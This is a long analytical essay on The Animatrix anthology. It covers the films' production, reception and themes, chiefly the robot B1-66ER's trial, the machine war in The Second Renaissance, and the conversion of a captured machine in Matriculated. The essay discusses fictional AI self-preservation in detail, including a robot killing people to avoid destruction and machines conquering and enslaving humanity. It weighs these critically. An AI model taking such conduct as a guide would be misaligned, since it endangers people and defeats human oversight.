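# The Animatrix (2003): Machine Minds, War and Rights in Nine Animated Shorts

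## What The Animatrix is and how its nine films show machines

The Animatrix is an anthology of nine short animated films set in the world of The Matrix, the 1999 science fiction film by Lana and Lilly Wachowski. The Wachowskis produced the anthology, and seven directors, most of them Japanese, made the films. Warner Home Video released it on 3 June 2003, between the second and third Matrix films. Some of the shorts fill in the history of the series, and others are side stories. The Second Renaissance, in two parts, runs from the trial of a servant robot called B1-66ER to a war between humanity and Zero One, a nation of machines. In Matriculated, humans try to win over a captured machine called a "runner". The other six films have less to do with machine minds, and in most of them the machines are soldiers or police.

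### The world of the 1999 film

In The Matrix, a programmer and hacker named Neo learns that the city he lives in is a simulation. His real body has spent its whole life in a pod, one of a vast number in a power plant run by intelligent machines that defeated humanity in a war long before. The machines draw energy from the bodies and keep the minds quiet with the Matrix, a simulated world modelled on the end of the twentieth century. (Using people as batteries breaks the second law of thermodynamics, as Person (2003) complained in *The Animatrix*, but the films depend on the premise.) The humans outside the Matrix have an underground city, Zion, and a fleet of hovercraft. From these ships, crews broadcast their minds into the Matrix, look for people who already suspect something is wrong, and offer them a red pill. Anyone who takes it wakes up in their pod, and a ship collects them.

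Freed people can bend the rules of the Matrix when they go back in, but if they die there, they also die in the real world. Agents are programs that look like men in suits and sunglasses. They police the Matrix, hunt freed people there, and can take over the body of anyone plugged in, so any passer-by can become one. Sentinels are flying machines with tentacles that hunt free humans in the real world. Cypher, a crew member in the 1999 film, regrets taking the red pill and betrays his friends for a comfortable life back in the simulation.

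### How the anthology came about

The Wachowskis had borrowed a good deal from Japanese animation for The Matrix, and on a press tour of Japan they met some of the directors they admired. Peszko (2003) and Patten (2003), in separate articles both titled *The Animatrix*, date that tour to 1997, which can't be right because The Matrix opened in 1999. Peszko also writes that the producer Joel Silver returned to Tokyo several months later to promote Romeo Must Die, which came out in 2000, so the tour more likely took place in 1999. On that second trip, Silver recruited Michael Arias, an American effects and software specialist living in Tokyo, to produce The Animatrix.

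The Animatrix began as an idea for a television series. Arias told the Los Angeles Times in *Inspired by the film they inspired* that he and Eiko Tanaka, the president of the animation house Studio 4°C, talked Silver out of it because a series would leave too little time for the handcrafted animation the Wachowskis liked. Anthologies were not unusual in Japan, and Arias named Memories and Manie Manie as models in Computer Graphics World. Industry sources told the Los Angeles Times that the budget was around $15 million, which was small for a Hollywood feature but lavish for Tokyo, where Jin-Roh (1999) was a big production at about $5 million.

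"There is no overall story line," Arias told Peszko in *Deeper into the Animatrix*. He thought that, apart from the two-part Second Renaissance, the films had nothing in common except their "Matrix-ness". The Animatrix therefore has no single view of machines to quote. The Wachowskis wrote treatments for four of the nine films: both parts of The Second Renaissance, Kid's Story and Final Flight of the Osiris. The directors of the other five pitched their own.

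Accounts differ on how much the Wachowskis controlled the rest. Patten describes a very light hand, mostly checking that each film fitted their universe. Doyle (2003), in *The Matrix*, a magazine cover story on the animation, says they supervised closely from concept to post-production. Arias told Peszko that they rejected some submissions outright, asked for changes to others, and simply liked the rest. His account falls between the other two and is more believable because it is specific. Shinichiro Watanabe, who directed Kid's Story, told the Los Angeles Times that their synopsis covered only about half of the finished film. His staff worried about the Wachowskis' reaction as he expanded it, but the pair liked the result. So the Wachowskis approved every depiction of machines in the anthology but came up with fewer than half of them.

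Each film got a number roughly in order of production, and those numbers became the running order on the disc. Arias told Justin and Coleman (2003), in *A Talk with Michael Arias*, that he found out too late to change the order. So it is more or less an accident that the collection opens with a machine army and closes with a machine that changes sides.

The credits below follow Arias's own page on *The Animatrix*.

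| Film | Director | Writer | Studio | Machines shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final Flight of the Osiris | Andy Jones | The Wachowskis | Square USA (credited as Square Pictures) | Sentinels, drilling machines |
| The Second Renaissance, Parts I and II | Mahiro Maeda | Maeda, from a story by the Wachowskis | Studio 4°C | Servant robots, the citizens and armies of Zero One, the Instructor (an artificial archive guide) |
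| Kid's Story | Shinichiro Watanabe | Watanabe, from a story by the Wachowskis | Studio 4°C | Agents |
| Program | Yoshiaki Kawajiri | Kawajiri | Madhouse | None in person; a simulated man speaks up for them |
| World Record | Takeshi Koike | Kawajiri | Madhouse | Agents, one Sentinel |
| Beyond | Koji Morimoto | Morimoto | Studio 4°C | Agents |
| A Detective Story | Shinichiro Watanabe | Watanabe | Studio 4°C | Agents |
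| Matriculated | Peter Chung | Chung | DNA (Seoul) | Runners, Sentinels, machines on the human side |

### Release, sales and reviews

The Second Renaissance Part I was released first, streaming free on the official website from 4 February 2003. By May the site had added Part II, Program and A Detective Story. Millions of fans logged on. Final Flight of the Osiris opened in cinemas on 21 March, shown before screenings of the feature Dreamcatcher. All nine films came out on disc and videotape in June.

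The films sold well, though the total is uncertain. The usual figures are 2.7 million copies and $68 million in revenue, but Patten noted at the time that Warner Home Video did not release sales figures. In Japan, the anthology sold more than 100,000 copies in six days, according to *Animatrix does well in Japan* (Macdonald, 2003). In Britain, it reached number one on the DVD chart and spent seven weeks in the top 100, according to Official Charts' listing for *The Animatrix*. Berryhill (2003), in *Animatrix Dominating Anime Sales*, thought the anthology might be the best-selling anime of the year.

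Critics mostly liked *The Animatrix*, but few reviewed it. In December 2026, its Rotten Tomatoes page showed 86% positive from fourteen reviews and an audience score of 78% from more than 100,000 ratings. In 2004 it won an Annie Award, the American animation industry's prize, for best home entertainment production. Critics commonly complain that the anthology is uneven. Person called everything else "essentially filler" beside The Second Renaissance, but spent most of the review attacking that film's science. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Animatrix, The* rates the shorts as probably the best thing from a disappointing round of sequels. *The Matrix Officially Changed Genres With Its Most Underrated Movie* (Pitman, 2026) credits the anthology with much of what is known about the history of this fictional world.

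### An army of Sentinels

In Final Flight of the Osiris, the crew of the hovercraft Osiris run into a Sentinel army on the surface directly above Zion, where giant drills are already cutting down towards the city. They can't outrun it. One of the crew, Jue, enters the Matrix and leaves a warning by dropping a package into a mailbox. Her captain, Thadeus, defends the ship until the Sentinels break in and it explodes. Jue then falls dead in the simulated street.

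No Sentinel in the film speaks or stands out from the rest, partly because of how they were animated. Some shots hold tens of thousands of them. Doyle explains that Mach Kobayashi, a programmer on the film, wrote a "flocking" system that treated the Sentinels as particles, so that the crowd would seem to move together. The Wachowskis liked the coiling effect enough to use it again in The Matrix Reloaded. This is a very good way to make machines frightening, but it leaves no room for individual desires, so it would not suit a story like that of B1-66ER, a single robot who has a name and is tried in court.

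### Agents at work

Kid's Story is the plainest of the Agent films, and its Agents are more or less armed enforcers of school discipline. Michael Popper, a teenager who feels more awake in his dreams than at school, gets a phone call from Neo warning him that Agents are coming. They chase him through the school. Bright Lights Film Journal's *Masters of anime riff on The Matrix in this sizzling collection* notes that one of them is his own teacher. Cornered on the roof, he jumps and wakes up in the real world without anyone's help, which Neo's crew had thought impossible.

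The Agents have a harder job in World Record. Dan Davis, a sprinter, has lost his gold medal and his 8.99-second record for the 100 metres over alleged drug use, and he runs again to prove the officials wrong. Four Agents watch from the stadium. His leg muscles rupture mid-race, but he keeps running, and the effort starts to break his connection to the Matrix. Three of the Agents take over the runners closest to him but still can't catch him. Davis briefly wakes in his pod and sees the power plant. A Sentinel clamps him back in with electrical restraints, and he crashes over the finish line in 8.72 seconds. Later, he sits in a hospital wheelchair while an Agent reports by phone that his memory of the race is gone and that he will never walk again. Davis whispers "Free", and the Agent gets angry, which is about as much inner life as any Agent shows in these films. Davis then breaks his restraints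 and manages a few steps.

In Morimoto's Beyond, the machines repair a fault in the Matrix, and nobody dies. Yoko, who is fourteen, goes looking for her cat and finds a derelict house where the Matrix is malfunctioning. Broken bottles put themselves back together, rain falls from a sunny sky, and the local children have discovered a spot where they can float. Then an Agent arrives with a truck and a team of rat exterminators and clears everyone out. By the next day the place is a car park. The machines aren't hostile to the children, but their repair removes the only interesting place in the neighbourhood.

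A Detective Story is the only one of the six in which fighting a machine means shooting a person the audience likes. An anonymous caller hires Ash, a struggling private detective, to find the hacker Trinity, one of Neo's allies. Of the detectives who tried before him, one killed himself, one disappeared and one went mad. Ash finds Trinity on a train, and she removes a bug that the Agents had planted in his eye during what he thought was a dream. The Agents arrive at once. Ash and Trinity fight them together until one starts to take over Ash's body, and Trinity shoots him to stop it.

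The Agents may be a comment on human officials more than a view of artificial minds. Arias told Justin and Coleman that he saw the power plant and its simulation as a metaphor for the rules, governments and authorities that decide so much of what people do, though he was careful to call this his own interpretation. It suits these four films well. Without the computing, the Agents are still recognisable as policemen, record-keepers and men from the council, and on that reading we learn little about robots from them.

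### Program and the offer of peace

In Program, a man named Duo argues for making peace with the machines. Cis, a fighter from Zion who knows him, is in her favourite training simulation, a battle in feudal Japan, when he joins her as a samurai and they spar. He tells her he has blocked the signal so that nobody can listen, and she expects him to propose. Instead, he asks her to go back into the Matrix with him. He says he has already contacted the machines and that this is the only way to find peace before it is too late. The Matrix 101's *The Animatrix*, a fan guide, quotes him as saying "what's real doesn't matter, what's important is how we live our lives". When Cis objects that they already know the truth, he reminds her that the machines can make people forget, according to Matrix Resolutions' *Animatrix*, another fan summary. She refuses, and the sparring turns into a real fight. She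 snaps his blade and stabs him in the throat with the broken end, and he dies telling her he loves her.

Then she wakes up, and the encounter turns out to have been a test. Kaiser, the man in charge, tells her she has met its targets, and she punches him in the face. He remarks that she passed, apart from the punch.

Both fan sites compare Duo with Cypher, and Matrix Resolutions speculates, sensibly, that Zion introduced the test after Cypher's betrayal. The film is a weaker argument about peace than it looks. Duo offers a private surrender, in which two people return to the pods with their memories wiped. Since the humans scripted him, his contact with the machines never happened, so the film doesn't show what terms the machines would accept. It shows more about Zion, where people fail the test if they want peace badly enough to act on it.

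The Duo whom Cis kills is himself an artificial character, made by humans, who argues, pleads and claims to love her. Cis is furious that he wasn't real. Nobody in Kawajiri's film asks whether he was anything more than part of a test, and it gives no evidence either way.

### Which films take a machine's side of things

None of these six films follows events from a machine's point of view. The Agents talk only about their immediate task, and Duo speaks for the machines but is not one. World Record fits less neatly because its opening narrator seems to be the Instructor, the artificial guide who narrates The Second Renaissance, but that narrator talks about the rare humans who notice the Matrix.

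Two stories show the machines' side. In The Second Renaissance, the Instructor tells the history of the war and a robot explains why it killed. Matriculated follows a runner through experiences that humans have designed for it. Going by Doyle's running times, the two stories last about 35 minutes in total, a little over a third of the anthology. These sympathetic portrayals come from different writers. Chung invented Matriculated, while the Wachowskis wrote the story of The Second Renaissance and also wrote Final Flight of the Osiris, in which the machines are a faceless swarm.

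## The Second Renaissance: from a robot's trial to a war

The Second Renaissance is a history lesson told in two short films. It opens in the Zion Archives, where the Instructor presents historical file 12-1 in the language of Genesis. Humans build thinking machines in their own likeness, live idly off the machines' work and give them no respect. Then the servant robot B1-66ER kills its owner, and the rest of the story follows from how people respond.

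### The trial of B1-66ER

The Wachowskis had already told part of this story in "Bits and Pieces of Information", a comic for The Matrix's website drawn by Geof Darrow, a concept artist on the film. The title echoes a line that Morpheus, the captain who frees Neo, says in the 1999 film when he admits how little Zion knows about the war. Sketches of Time's *Robot Representatives From Zero One* describes the short as a documentary retelling of the comic.

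According to Matrix Wiki, a fan encyclopedia that draws on both versions, B1-66ER belonged to a millionaire named Gerrard E. Krause, who wanted it destroyed. The robot killed Krause, several of his chihuahuas and Martin Koots, a ReTool and Die employee who had come to deactivate it. New York State tried it for murder. B1-66ER testified that it did not want to die. The prosecution argued that an owner has the right to destroy his property. The defence lawyer, Clarence Drummond, warned against repeating an old injustice and asked the court to judge the robot as it would a human being. The court ordered the robot's destruction.

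The two sides don't answer each other's arguments. Neither disputes that Krause owned B1-66ER or that the robot wanted to live. With its unstated steps filled in, the robot's defence is roughly that it wanted to go on living, and that anything that wants to go on living has moral status, meaning that it matters for its own sake and can be wronged. The argument continues that Krause and Koots were about to wrong the robot by killing it, and that anyone may use deadly force against a killer when nothing milder will work.

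The argument depends heavily on what "want" means. People say that a chess program wants to protect its king, but nobody wrongs the program by closing it. A want probably matters morally only if it belongs to someone for whom things can go well or badly, and philosophers disagree about whether that requires conscious feeling. B1-66ER acted on its desire without instruction and could explain itself afterwards, which is good evidence that it had a goal of staying alive but weaker evidence that it felt anything about dying. Person complains that the Wachowskis skip the most important moment in the history, when the machines became sentient. He is criticizing the plot, but the omission also weakens the argument, because viewers have to take the robot's inner life on trust.

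Even if B1-66ER had moral status, that alone would not give it a right to life. A dog can be wronged, yet in many countries its owner may have it put down. B1-66ER has a better case than the dog because it understands what death is, objects to it and gives reasons.

The prosecution's argument is weaker than it sounds, because ownership determines who controls a thing but not whether the thing can be wronged. Dogs are also property, yet the law punishes owners who torture them. Weird Things' *dissecting the sentient robots of modern sci-fi* (2010) makes the prosecution's point about real machines, that they are property. This describes the law correctly, but Drummond wants the court to reconsider that law.

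The murder charge is also awkward for the prosecution, because it treats the robot as someone who could have obeyed the law and chose not to. If B1-66ER were only property, it would be a faulty product, like a lift that falls, and the police would investigate the manufacturer instead.

Yet American slave states put people on trial while treating them as property. In Missouri in 1855, an enslaved woman named Celia stood trial for killing her owner, Robert Newsom, who had repeatedly raped her. The judge refused to let the jury consider self-defence, and the state hanged her. So a court can hold legal property to the duties of a person while denying it the protections. According to Matrix Wiki, some of B1-66ER's supporters tried to buy it from the state, which fits this history well.

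Self-defence usually requires a threat that is unlawful, close at hand and impossible to avoid by milder means. In this world the threat to B1-66ER was lawful, so the plea fails in court unless the robot counts as a person. The moral case is stronger. If B1-66ER had a person's claim to life, then Krause was arranging its death, and it had no police to call. Killing Koots is harder to excuse because he was doing a routine job that he had every reason to think harmless, and killing the chihuahuas is harder still. Whether the robot could have run away, or held the two men off without killing them, would matter a good deal for a human defendant.

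Later retellings can leave out these complications. Factory International's *free your mind show outline*, for a stage version of The Matrix, says only that B1-66ER "fights for their survival".

### Dred Scott and Bigger Thomas

Drummond invokes slavery in his closing speech by quoting Dred Scott v. Sandford, the case of an enslaved man who sued for his family's freedom. On 6 March 1857, the US Supreme Court ruled by seven to two that the Scotts could never be American citizens and so had no right to sue in federal court, as Equal Justice Initiative's *Dred Scott* recounts. The precedent shows that a respected court can be confident about who lacks rights and be terribly wrong, which gives Drummond a reason to ask for caution. It doesn't establish whether denying robots rights is the same mistake, because that depends on what robots are like.

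If the digits are read as letters, the robot's name, B1-66ER, becomes "BIGGER", the first name of Bigger Thomas, the main character of Richard Wright's novel Native Son (1940). The Matrix 101 reports this reference only as a suggestion, while Matrix Wiki treats it as fact. It is probably deliberate, since the trial also refers to Dred Scott.

Bigger is a poor young black man in 1930s Chicago who works as a driver for a rich white family. He smothers the family's daughter while trying to keep her quiet, terrified that her blind mother will discover him in the bedroom. Later he deliberately murders his girlfriend, Bessie. His lawyer enters a guilty plea and asks for mercy, arguing that society shares the blame because it taught Bigger little except fear. B1-66ER, by contrast, claims that it had to kill. The lawyer's argument fits the Instructor's account of loyal servants whom nobody respected,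 but the Instructor also treats B1-66ER as something like a founding hero, which Wright doesn't do with Bigger.

### From the verdict to the bombing of Zero One

The authorities ordered the destruction of all robots of the same kind, when they could have destroyed only the one. Robots and human sympathisers marched together, and troops and police killed both. In the purge that followed, governments and vigilantes destroyed machines in huge numbers and dumped them in landfills and the sea. In one scene, men in the street beat what looks like a woman until her false skin comes off, and she cries out "I'm real". The order to destroy the robots seems to be the worst human decision in the story, at least before the bombing, because it punished millions of machines that had killed nobody and left obedient robots with no reason to stay obedient.

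The survivors went to Mesopotamia and founded Zero One, which the Instructor calls their "promised land". Person asks how they managed to found a country with the whole world against them, and a TV Tropes contributor points out that the land must have belonged to some human nation. So the machines also had a choice about where to settle and whose permission to ask, but the Instructor doesn't discuss it.

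Zero One then became rich as its factories supplied the world with consumer goods and better artificial intelligence. Its currency rose, and human nations' credit ratings fell. It is hard to blame anyone at this stage, since Zero One sold things that people wanted to buy. Still, human governments could have taxed the imports or helped the losing industries, and Zero One could have shared some of its profits with the countries it was ruining. Even Person, who dislikes most of the plot, found this part "almost believable".

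The United Nations answered with sanctions and a naval blockade. Zero One sent two ambassadors to ask for membership, with plans for a stable and civil relationship between the two sides. Summaries differ on whether the blockade was already in place by then. The delegates refused, and security guards attacked the ambassadors. This was the easiest chance for peace, and the humans alone were responsible for losing it. Viewers never learn the plan's terms, so the humans may have had reasons to reject it, but they had no good reason to attack the ambassadors.

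Humans then bombed Zero One with nuclear weapons. The Instructor explains that the machines had little to fear from radiation and heat. Person considers this one of the most absurd statements in science fiction cinema, because no metal survives the centre of a nuclear explosion.

### The machines' own choices

The machines had mostly reacted until this point, but now they fought back, and one nation after another surrendered its territory. Self-defence plainly justifies stopping the bombers, but much less clearly justifies taking over country after country. The Instructor mentions no offer of peace from Zero One while it was winning.

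The human leaders could have sued for peace then too, but they chose Operation Dark Storm, which blacked out the sky to cut the machines off from solar power. Person objects that rain would soon wash the smoke away, but Collar, in *The Animatrix : Second Renaissance*, describes the cloud as nanomachines, which would explain why it stays up. According to Matrix Wiki's history of the war, the darkness doomed almost all plants and animals. The operation didn't work for long, because the machines found other sources of energy and built deadlier bodies.

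When the remaining leaders surrendered at the UN, Zero One's new ambassador signed the document and told the hall: "Hand over your flesh and a new world awaits you. We demand it." It then set off a nuclear bomb inside itself, killing everyone present and destroying New York. It is hard to see this as anything but murder, because the machines had already won.

The machines used the surviving humans as a power source. They had learned how by experimenting on prisoners, which Maeda shows at length. According to Matrix Wiki, the machines already had nuclear fusion, a far more efficient source of energy, and Morpheus also mentions fusion in the 1999 film. If so, they could have left the humans alone and still had power. Keeping humans in pods then looks more like revenge, or a way to subdue a dangerous enemy, than something the machines needed to survive.

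In the narration, the machines turn to the bodies of an enemy they have beaten as a power source, and the long accounts by The Matrix 101 and Matrix Wiki mention only captives. It is safer to leave out the claim, made in some plot summaries, that human allies of Zero One offered their own bodies during the war. That would mean the arrangement began with consent, which would change the story a good deal.

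The dates are also uncertain. Fans usually put the trial in 2090 but disagree about whether the war started in 2139 or 2148. The Matrix 101 gives no dates, and in *The Matrix* Morpheus can't tell Neo what year it is.

### How far to trust the Instructor

"In this world there are no villains," Maeda said in July 2002 in Matrix Fans' *Interview with Mahiro Maeda*, only people with different positions and values. He also said that the robots never intended to kill humanity and were trying to build a good relationship, and that the humans took revenge on them. These remarks don't fit together very well, because most viewers will pick a side if one wants friendship and the other wants revenge. The reviewer at The Matrix 101 did so after Part I. Part II is closer to having no villains, or perhaps to having villains on both sides. Maeda described the films as a reversal in which humans treat robots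 as objects and then machines study humans.

His account of what the robots wanted is good evidence but not conclusive, because the story wasn't his. He told the interviewer that when he sent the Wachowskis his own ideas, they asked him to stick closer to their version. In an earlier Matrix Fans interview, from November 2000, he described his task as visualising and expanding their outline.

Maeda also compared the film to "a lecture being given by artificial intelligence". He had first planned to follow a single character through the events, but dropped the idea in favour of the archive. As a result, one artificial voice describes everyone's motives. The Instructor calls the machines "loyal and pure" and their masters "strange, endlessly multiplying mammals", a phrase a human historian would probably not have used.

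The archive's account also sits uneasily with the 1999 film. Morpheus tells Neo that nobody knows who struck first, though he says humans darkened the sky, yet Zion's archive has footage of humans bombing Zero One first. The Wachowskis may simply have worked out the history later. Within the story, either Morpheus has never seen file 12-1 or he doesn't believe it. The later films give more reason to doubt the archive. In them, we learn that the machines have destroyed Zion five times and let twenty-three freed people start it again each time, so the machines could have supplied the records. Nothing in The Second Renaissance confirms this, but it would explain how a hidden city got such good footage of its enemy.

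However, a machine writing propaganda would probably leave out the experiments on prisoners and the bomb at the UN. The Instructor even asks for mercy "on man and machine for their sins". Zion's people also kept the file, though they had good reason to delete something that makes their ancestors look so bad. The sequence of events is therefore believable within this fictional world. The claims about who was pure and who was vain deserve much less trust, and the argument for the machines is weaker without them.

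### The borrowed atrocities

Much of the sympathy for the robots comes from scenes modelled on real killings. Maeda confirmed that he copied a famous photograph of an execution, and that he based the scene of a tank crushing a robot on Tiananmen Square and the scene of a bulldozer burying robots on Auschwitz. His interviewer called the man in the photograph a student, but Person correctly recognised him as the Viet Cong prisoner whom a police chief shot in Saigon in 1968. Maeda may also have been mistaken about Auschwitz, because the best-known film of a bulldozer pushing bodies into a pit comes from Bergen-Belsen, where British soldiers were burying the dead after liberating the camp.

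Such mistakes help to explain why some people object to the parallels. If a filmmaker can take an image from one camp, credit it to another and put robots in it, the actual victims have become visual shorthand. *Data Liberation, Data Revolution*, an undated set of class slides that places Dred Scott beside several robot stories, including this one, asks when such comparisons become condescending or trivialising. It reminds readers that Dred and Harriet Scott were human beings, not machines. Racists had to invent a difference between the Scotts and themselves, whereas robots really do differ from humans, and people can honestly doubt whether that difference matters.

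The ending makes this worse. The slides warn of stories in which "they", once given autonomy, conquer "us", and the machines of Zero One do conquer humanity and put people in pods. Slaveholders justified slavery with a similar fear of what freed people would do. A viewer who follows the parallel to the end would have to conclude that the slaveholders' fear was justified.

Person's complaint is more about craft. He uses the phrase "MESSAGE sledgehammer" for a scene in which hundreds of robots drag containers up ramps with ropes, like slaves in ancient Egypt, even though their world surely has cranes.

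Maeda's answer, as far as he gave one, was that he found it ironic that "the same things kept repeating throughout history". He knew the scenes were cruel and hoped viewers would use them to ask whether such behaviour is normal, and to imagine life from the other side of society. On this account, the comparison is mainly between the perpetrators. The man with the pistol and the tank crew do to robots what people like them have done to human beings, and viewers can recognise the behaviour without thinking that a robot is worth as much as a prisoner in Saigon.

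This is a fair defence of the execution and the tank, which show the killers and are about their cruelty. It works less well for the mass grave. If its source is the Belsen film, the men with the bulldozer were burying people whom others had killed, and Maeda turned them into the killers.

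## Matriculated: winning over a captured machine

In Matriculated, a small human team on the Earth's surface captures runners, the fast and intelligent machines that scout for human outposts, and puts them through a simulation in the hope that they will change sides. Peter Chung, the Korean-American animator who created the MTV series Aeon Flux, wrote and directed the sixteen-minute film. He described it to Doyle as "The Matrix in reverse", because humans build the virtual world and machines enter it. The title is partly a pun, since to matriculate is to enrol in a college or other body, and The Matrix 101 traces the word to a Latin diminutive of "matrix".

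### From the shoreline to the simulation

Alexa, one of the team, keeps watch over a shore littered with debris. When she sees two runners coming, she lets them chase her back to the laboratory, where a machine that already fights for the humans is waiting. The machine destroys one runner before the other destroys it, and Alexa knocks out the surviving runner with an electric shock.

The team then works on the runner's body so that it can connect to their equipment. The Matrix 101 calls this work modification, while Matrix Resolutions calls it repair. Chung doesn't show exactly what the team alters. A new socket would only give the runner a way into the simulation, but changing its memory or goals would be reprogramming. The team probably leaves its goals alone, since otherwise they would hardly need a simulation.

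The humans and the runner plug in together. The humans appear as shiny metallic figures who joke, play and show affection. They tease the runner and run away, and it chases them because its makers built it to attack. Some of them have sex in front of it, which Unshaved Mouse's *Shortstember*, a series of reviews of the anthology, drily calls "one way" to teach a machine the value of human beings. Then the runner loses its metal shell and gains a soft, nearly human body. The empty shell attacks the runner and the humans, who seem to risk themselves to save the runner.

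At the end of the dream, just after its old body has attacked it, the runner can go back to its machine form or stay human. It chooses to keep the human body, but the alarms go off before anyone can ask whether it wants to join a war.

### The argument over reprogramming

While they prepare the runner, the team discuss whether to reprogram it. Outlaw Vern's 2021 review of *The Animatrix* notes that they think reprogramming would be easier, but they want the runner to join them voluntarily. According to Unshaved Mouse, they expect it to do so because they believe a machine enslaved to its programming will want to be free. Matrix Wiki describes the aim as helping machines develop enough free will to override their orders to search and destroy.

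This reasoning has a gap. If programming fixes everything the runner wants, the runner has no wish to escape its programming. If it already has that wish, it is less enslaved than the humans suppose. The remaining possibility is that the simulation creates the wish, in which case the humans are supplying the desire they claim to be setting free.

Alexa is uneasy for a different reason. She objects that the process fools machines into believing the simulation is real, according to one poster's recollection in *Animatrix: Matriculation Question*, a Straight Dope message board thread. Nonaka, an engineer, answers that "to an artificial mind all reality is virtual". A machine knows the world only through signals, so it can't tell a real coast from a simulated one. Nonaka asks how Alexa can. She replies that she knows what dreaming is like, but when pressed she claims only that her own mind exists.

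Nonaka's point may be true, but using it to justify the deception would excuse too much. In the 1999 film, Morpheus tells Neo almost the same thing about people, in a speech quoted by The Take. He says that what they call real is electrical signals interpreted by the brain. If that made deception harmless, the machines did nothing wrong by building the Matrix. A deception can also harm someone who can't detect it, just as a person who can't spot a forged banknote still loses money when a shop refuses it. The runner leaves the simulation for a room where its new friends are dying, so the difference between the two worlds matters a good deal to it.

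### Reprogramming, persuasion and manipulation

Reprogramming changes a machine's goals directly, without its agreement. Persuasion offers reasons or experiences that the machine can weigh for itself, and leaves it able to refuse. Manipulation also works through the target's own thoughts and feelings, but it relies on deceiving the target or exploiting some weakness in its judgement. Philosophers disagree about where persuasion becomes manipulation. One rough check is whether the influence would last if the target found out how it worked.

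The games in the simulation do fairly well on this check, because humans really do play and joke, and the runner could learn that even from a demonstration it knew was staged. The rescue does badly, because the humans who designed the simulation arranged the shell's attack, and a runner that knew this would have much less reason to be grateful. The method therefore mixes persuasion with manipulation, and the manipulation comes just before the runner has to choose.

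Viewers have had trouble naming it too. Matrix Resolutions describes the alternative to reprogramming as a change of sides through "free will and brainwashing", which is an odd pair. The catalogue of ACMI, Australia's national museum of screen culture, says that the humans try to "reprogram" the machine, although they have decided against doing that. The word is probably just loose, but someone who thought the runner had no real chance to refuse might also choose it.

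### Does the runner choose freely?

The best evidence that the captured machine, a runner, has been won over comes from what it does outside the simulation. The attacking machines kill the team one by one until only Alexa is left, and she pleads with the runner for help. By then no human can punish it or control what it sees, and its old side has nearly won. The runner wakes, sees what is happening and destroys the last attacker, which a machine looking after itself would have had no reason to do.

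The humans' influence also doesn't rule out a free choice. Nobody picks the upbringing that forms their values, and adults control nearly everything small children see, yet most people think those children grow up able to choose. The runner's earlier loyalty also came from influences it hadn't chosen. *Playing around in a digital sandbox* (2021), a blog review, argues that the film turns a tool of deception and enslavement into a way to give machines the freedom to pick a side. Outlaw Vern likewise considers the humans' approach "very principled".

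Unshaved Mouse objects that the runner is free only as long as it makes the choice the humans consider correct, since they would never let it go back to killing them. That is true, but a captive can still sincerely change its mind, as some prisoners of war do. The humans' response to a refusal matters more, and Chung doesn't show it. If they would destroy the runner, or repeat the simulation until it agreed, their offer would be close to a threat. They could have offered to disarm it and leave it out of the war, but nobody suggests this.

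The captors' control over the runner's senses is harder to excuse. Children meet other adults, overhear arguments and eventually check what their parents told them, but inside the simulation the runner meets only what its captors have made, and all of it favours their side. They don't tell it about B1-66ER's trial or the bombing of Zero One. A fair attempt at persuasion would have included the case for the machines that The Second Renaissance presents.

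If the runner loves Alexa, that is a good reason to protect her but a poor guide to which side is right in the war. Its attack on the last machine doesn't show whether it has come round to humanity or only to her, because by the time it joins the fight she is the only human left to save. Its eyes turn from red to green, which Clayton Barr's guide to *Matriculated* on the fan site PopApostle identifies as the sign of a machine on the human side, but the colour doesn't explain why the runner changed.

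### What the machines do to humans

The humans' simulation invites comparison with the Matrix, but it differs in ways that favour the humans. Mann and Hochenedel's *Evil Demons, Saviors, and Simulacra in The Matrix* opens with lines in which Morpheus calls the Matrix "a prison for your mind". Most of its prisoners have known nothing else, whereas the runner has a life before the simulation to remember. The runner also stays inside only briefly, and the humans want it to come out and act.

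But the team doesn't ask the runner before plugging it in. Morpheus does ask Neo, who can refuse the red pill, though he knows very little about what he is accepting. The team could have done the same, perhaps by talking to the runner first. However, the resistance also deceives its own people with simulations, as the loyalty test in Program shows, so the runner isn't treated uniquely badly.

The machines had trouble winning acceptance too. In *Smith Interrogates Morpheus Transcript*, Agent Smith tells Morpheus that the first Matrix was a perfect world without suffering and that nobody would accept it. In *The Matrix Reloaded*, the program that designed the Matrix says nearly everyone accepted the simulation once they had a choice, even if they were barely aware of it. The machines therefore used choice to keep people captive, so offering one doesn't by itself prove that Alexa's team respects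 the runner. Chung seems to have reached this parallel independently, since he told Craig J. Clark in an interview for Animation World Network that the directors had only the first film to work from and that the producers kept the sequels secret.

### Alexa's last moments

The last attacker injures Alexa before the runner can destroy it. The runner lifts her gently, carries her to the place where the conversion happened and plugs a cable into the back of her head, then plugs itself in. Inside the simulation, it reaches out to her. She realises where she is, says "no" and screams, and her simulated body dissolves. The runner comes out to find her dead. In the last shot, it sits where she sat at the beginning, looking out to sea.

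Contributors to the Straight Dope thread disagree sharply about what the runner was doing. One thinks it has "craving, but no empathy", like a toddler who doesn't yet understand that others may not want what he wants. That contributor believes rape would inevitably follow. Another replies that the runner only holds out a hand and looks hurt when she pulls away. The reply is closer to what Chung shows, since the runner never uses force on her inside the simulation, though it did put her there without asking.

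The runner may have connected Alexa to the simulation out of love. She was unconscious and dying, and doctors treat unconscious patients without asking because they assume the patient would want to live. The simulation was also the only place where the runner had known her as anything but prey. Matrix Wiki takes the final scene to mean that the runner now understands death because it has felt loss, while Barr thinks it may feel some sorrow.

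The Matrix 101 is harsher about the humans' method, calling the conversion "all too successful". On its reading, the runner now prefers the simulation and wants Alexa to stay there forever. The humans had plugged in an unconscious captive and shown it a world they thought better, and the runner then does much the same to Alexa. This reading explains the ending best, and it is compatible with the runner loving her. The runner learned to care about her from people who never asked for its consent, so it is not surprising that it plugs her in without asking.

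Whether the runner harmed her depends partly on how she died. Matrix Wiki says she died of her injuries, in which case the runner gave her a terrible last minute but didn't kill her. Unshaved Mouse says she died of shock, which would mean the runner killed her accidentally.

Alexa's horror doesn't have to mean that she despises machines, though the contributor who began the thread suggests it does. All her friends are dead, and she may believe she can never leave. She also has a socket in her head, which people born outside the Matrix lack in the 1999 film, so she probably began life in a pod. Being plugged in again by a machine makes her situation worse.

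### Chung's intentions and the critics

Chung told Scott Thill in an interview about the live-action Aeon Flux that "the virtual reality sequence in that film is the film." He said many viewers hadn't understood that the robot was the main character. He didn't think the robot would speak English, so he wanted the audience to receive information through it and experience virtual reality for themselves. He said a lot of people hated the result, especially Matrix fans.

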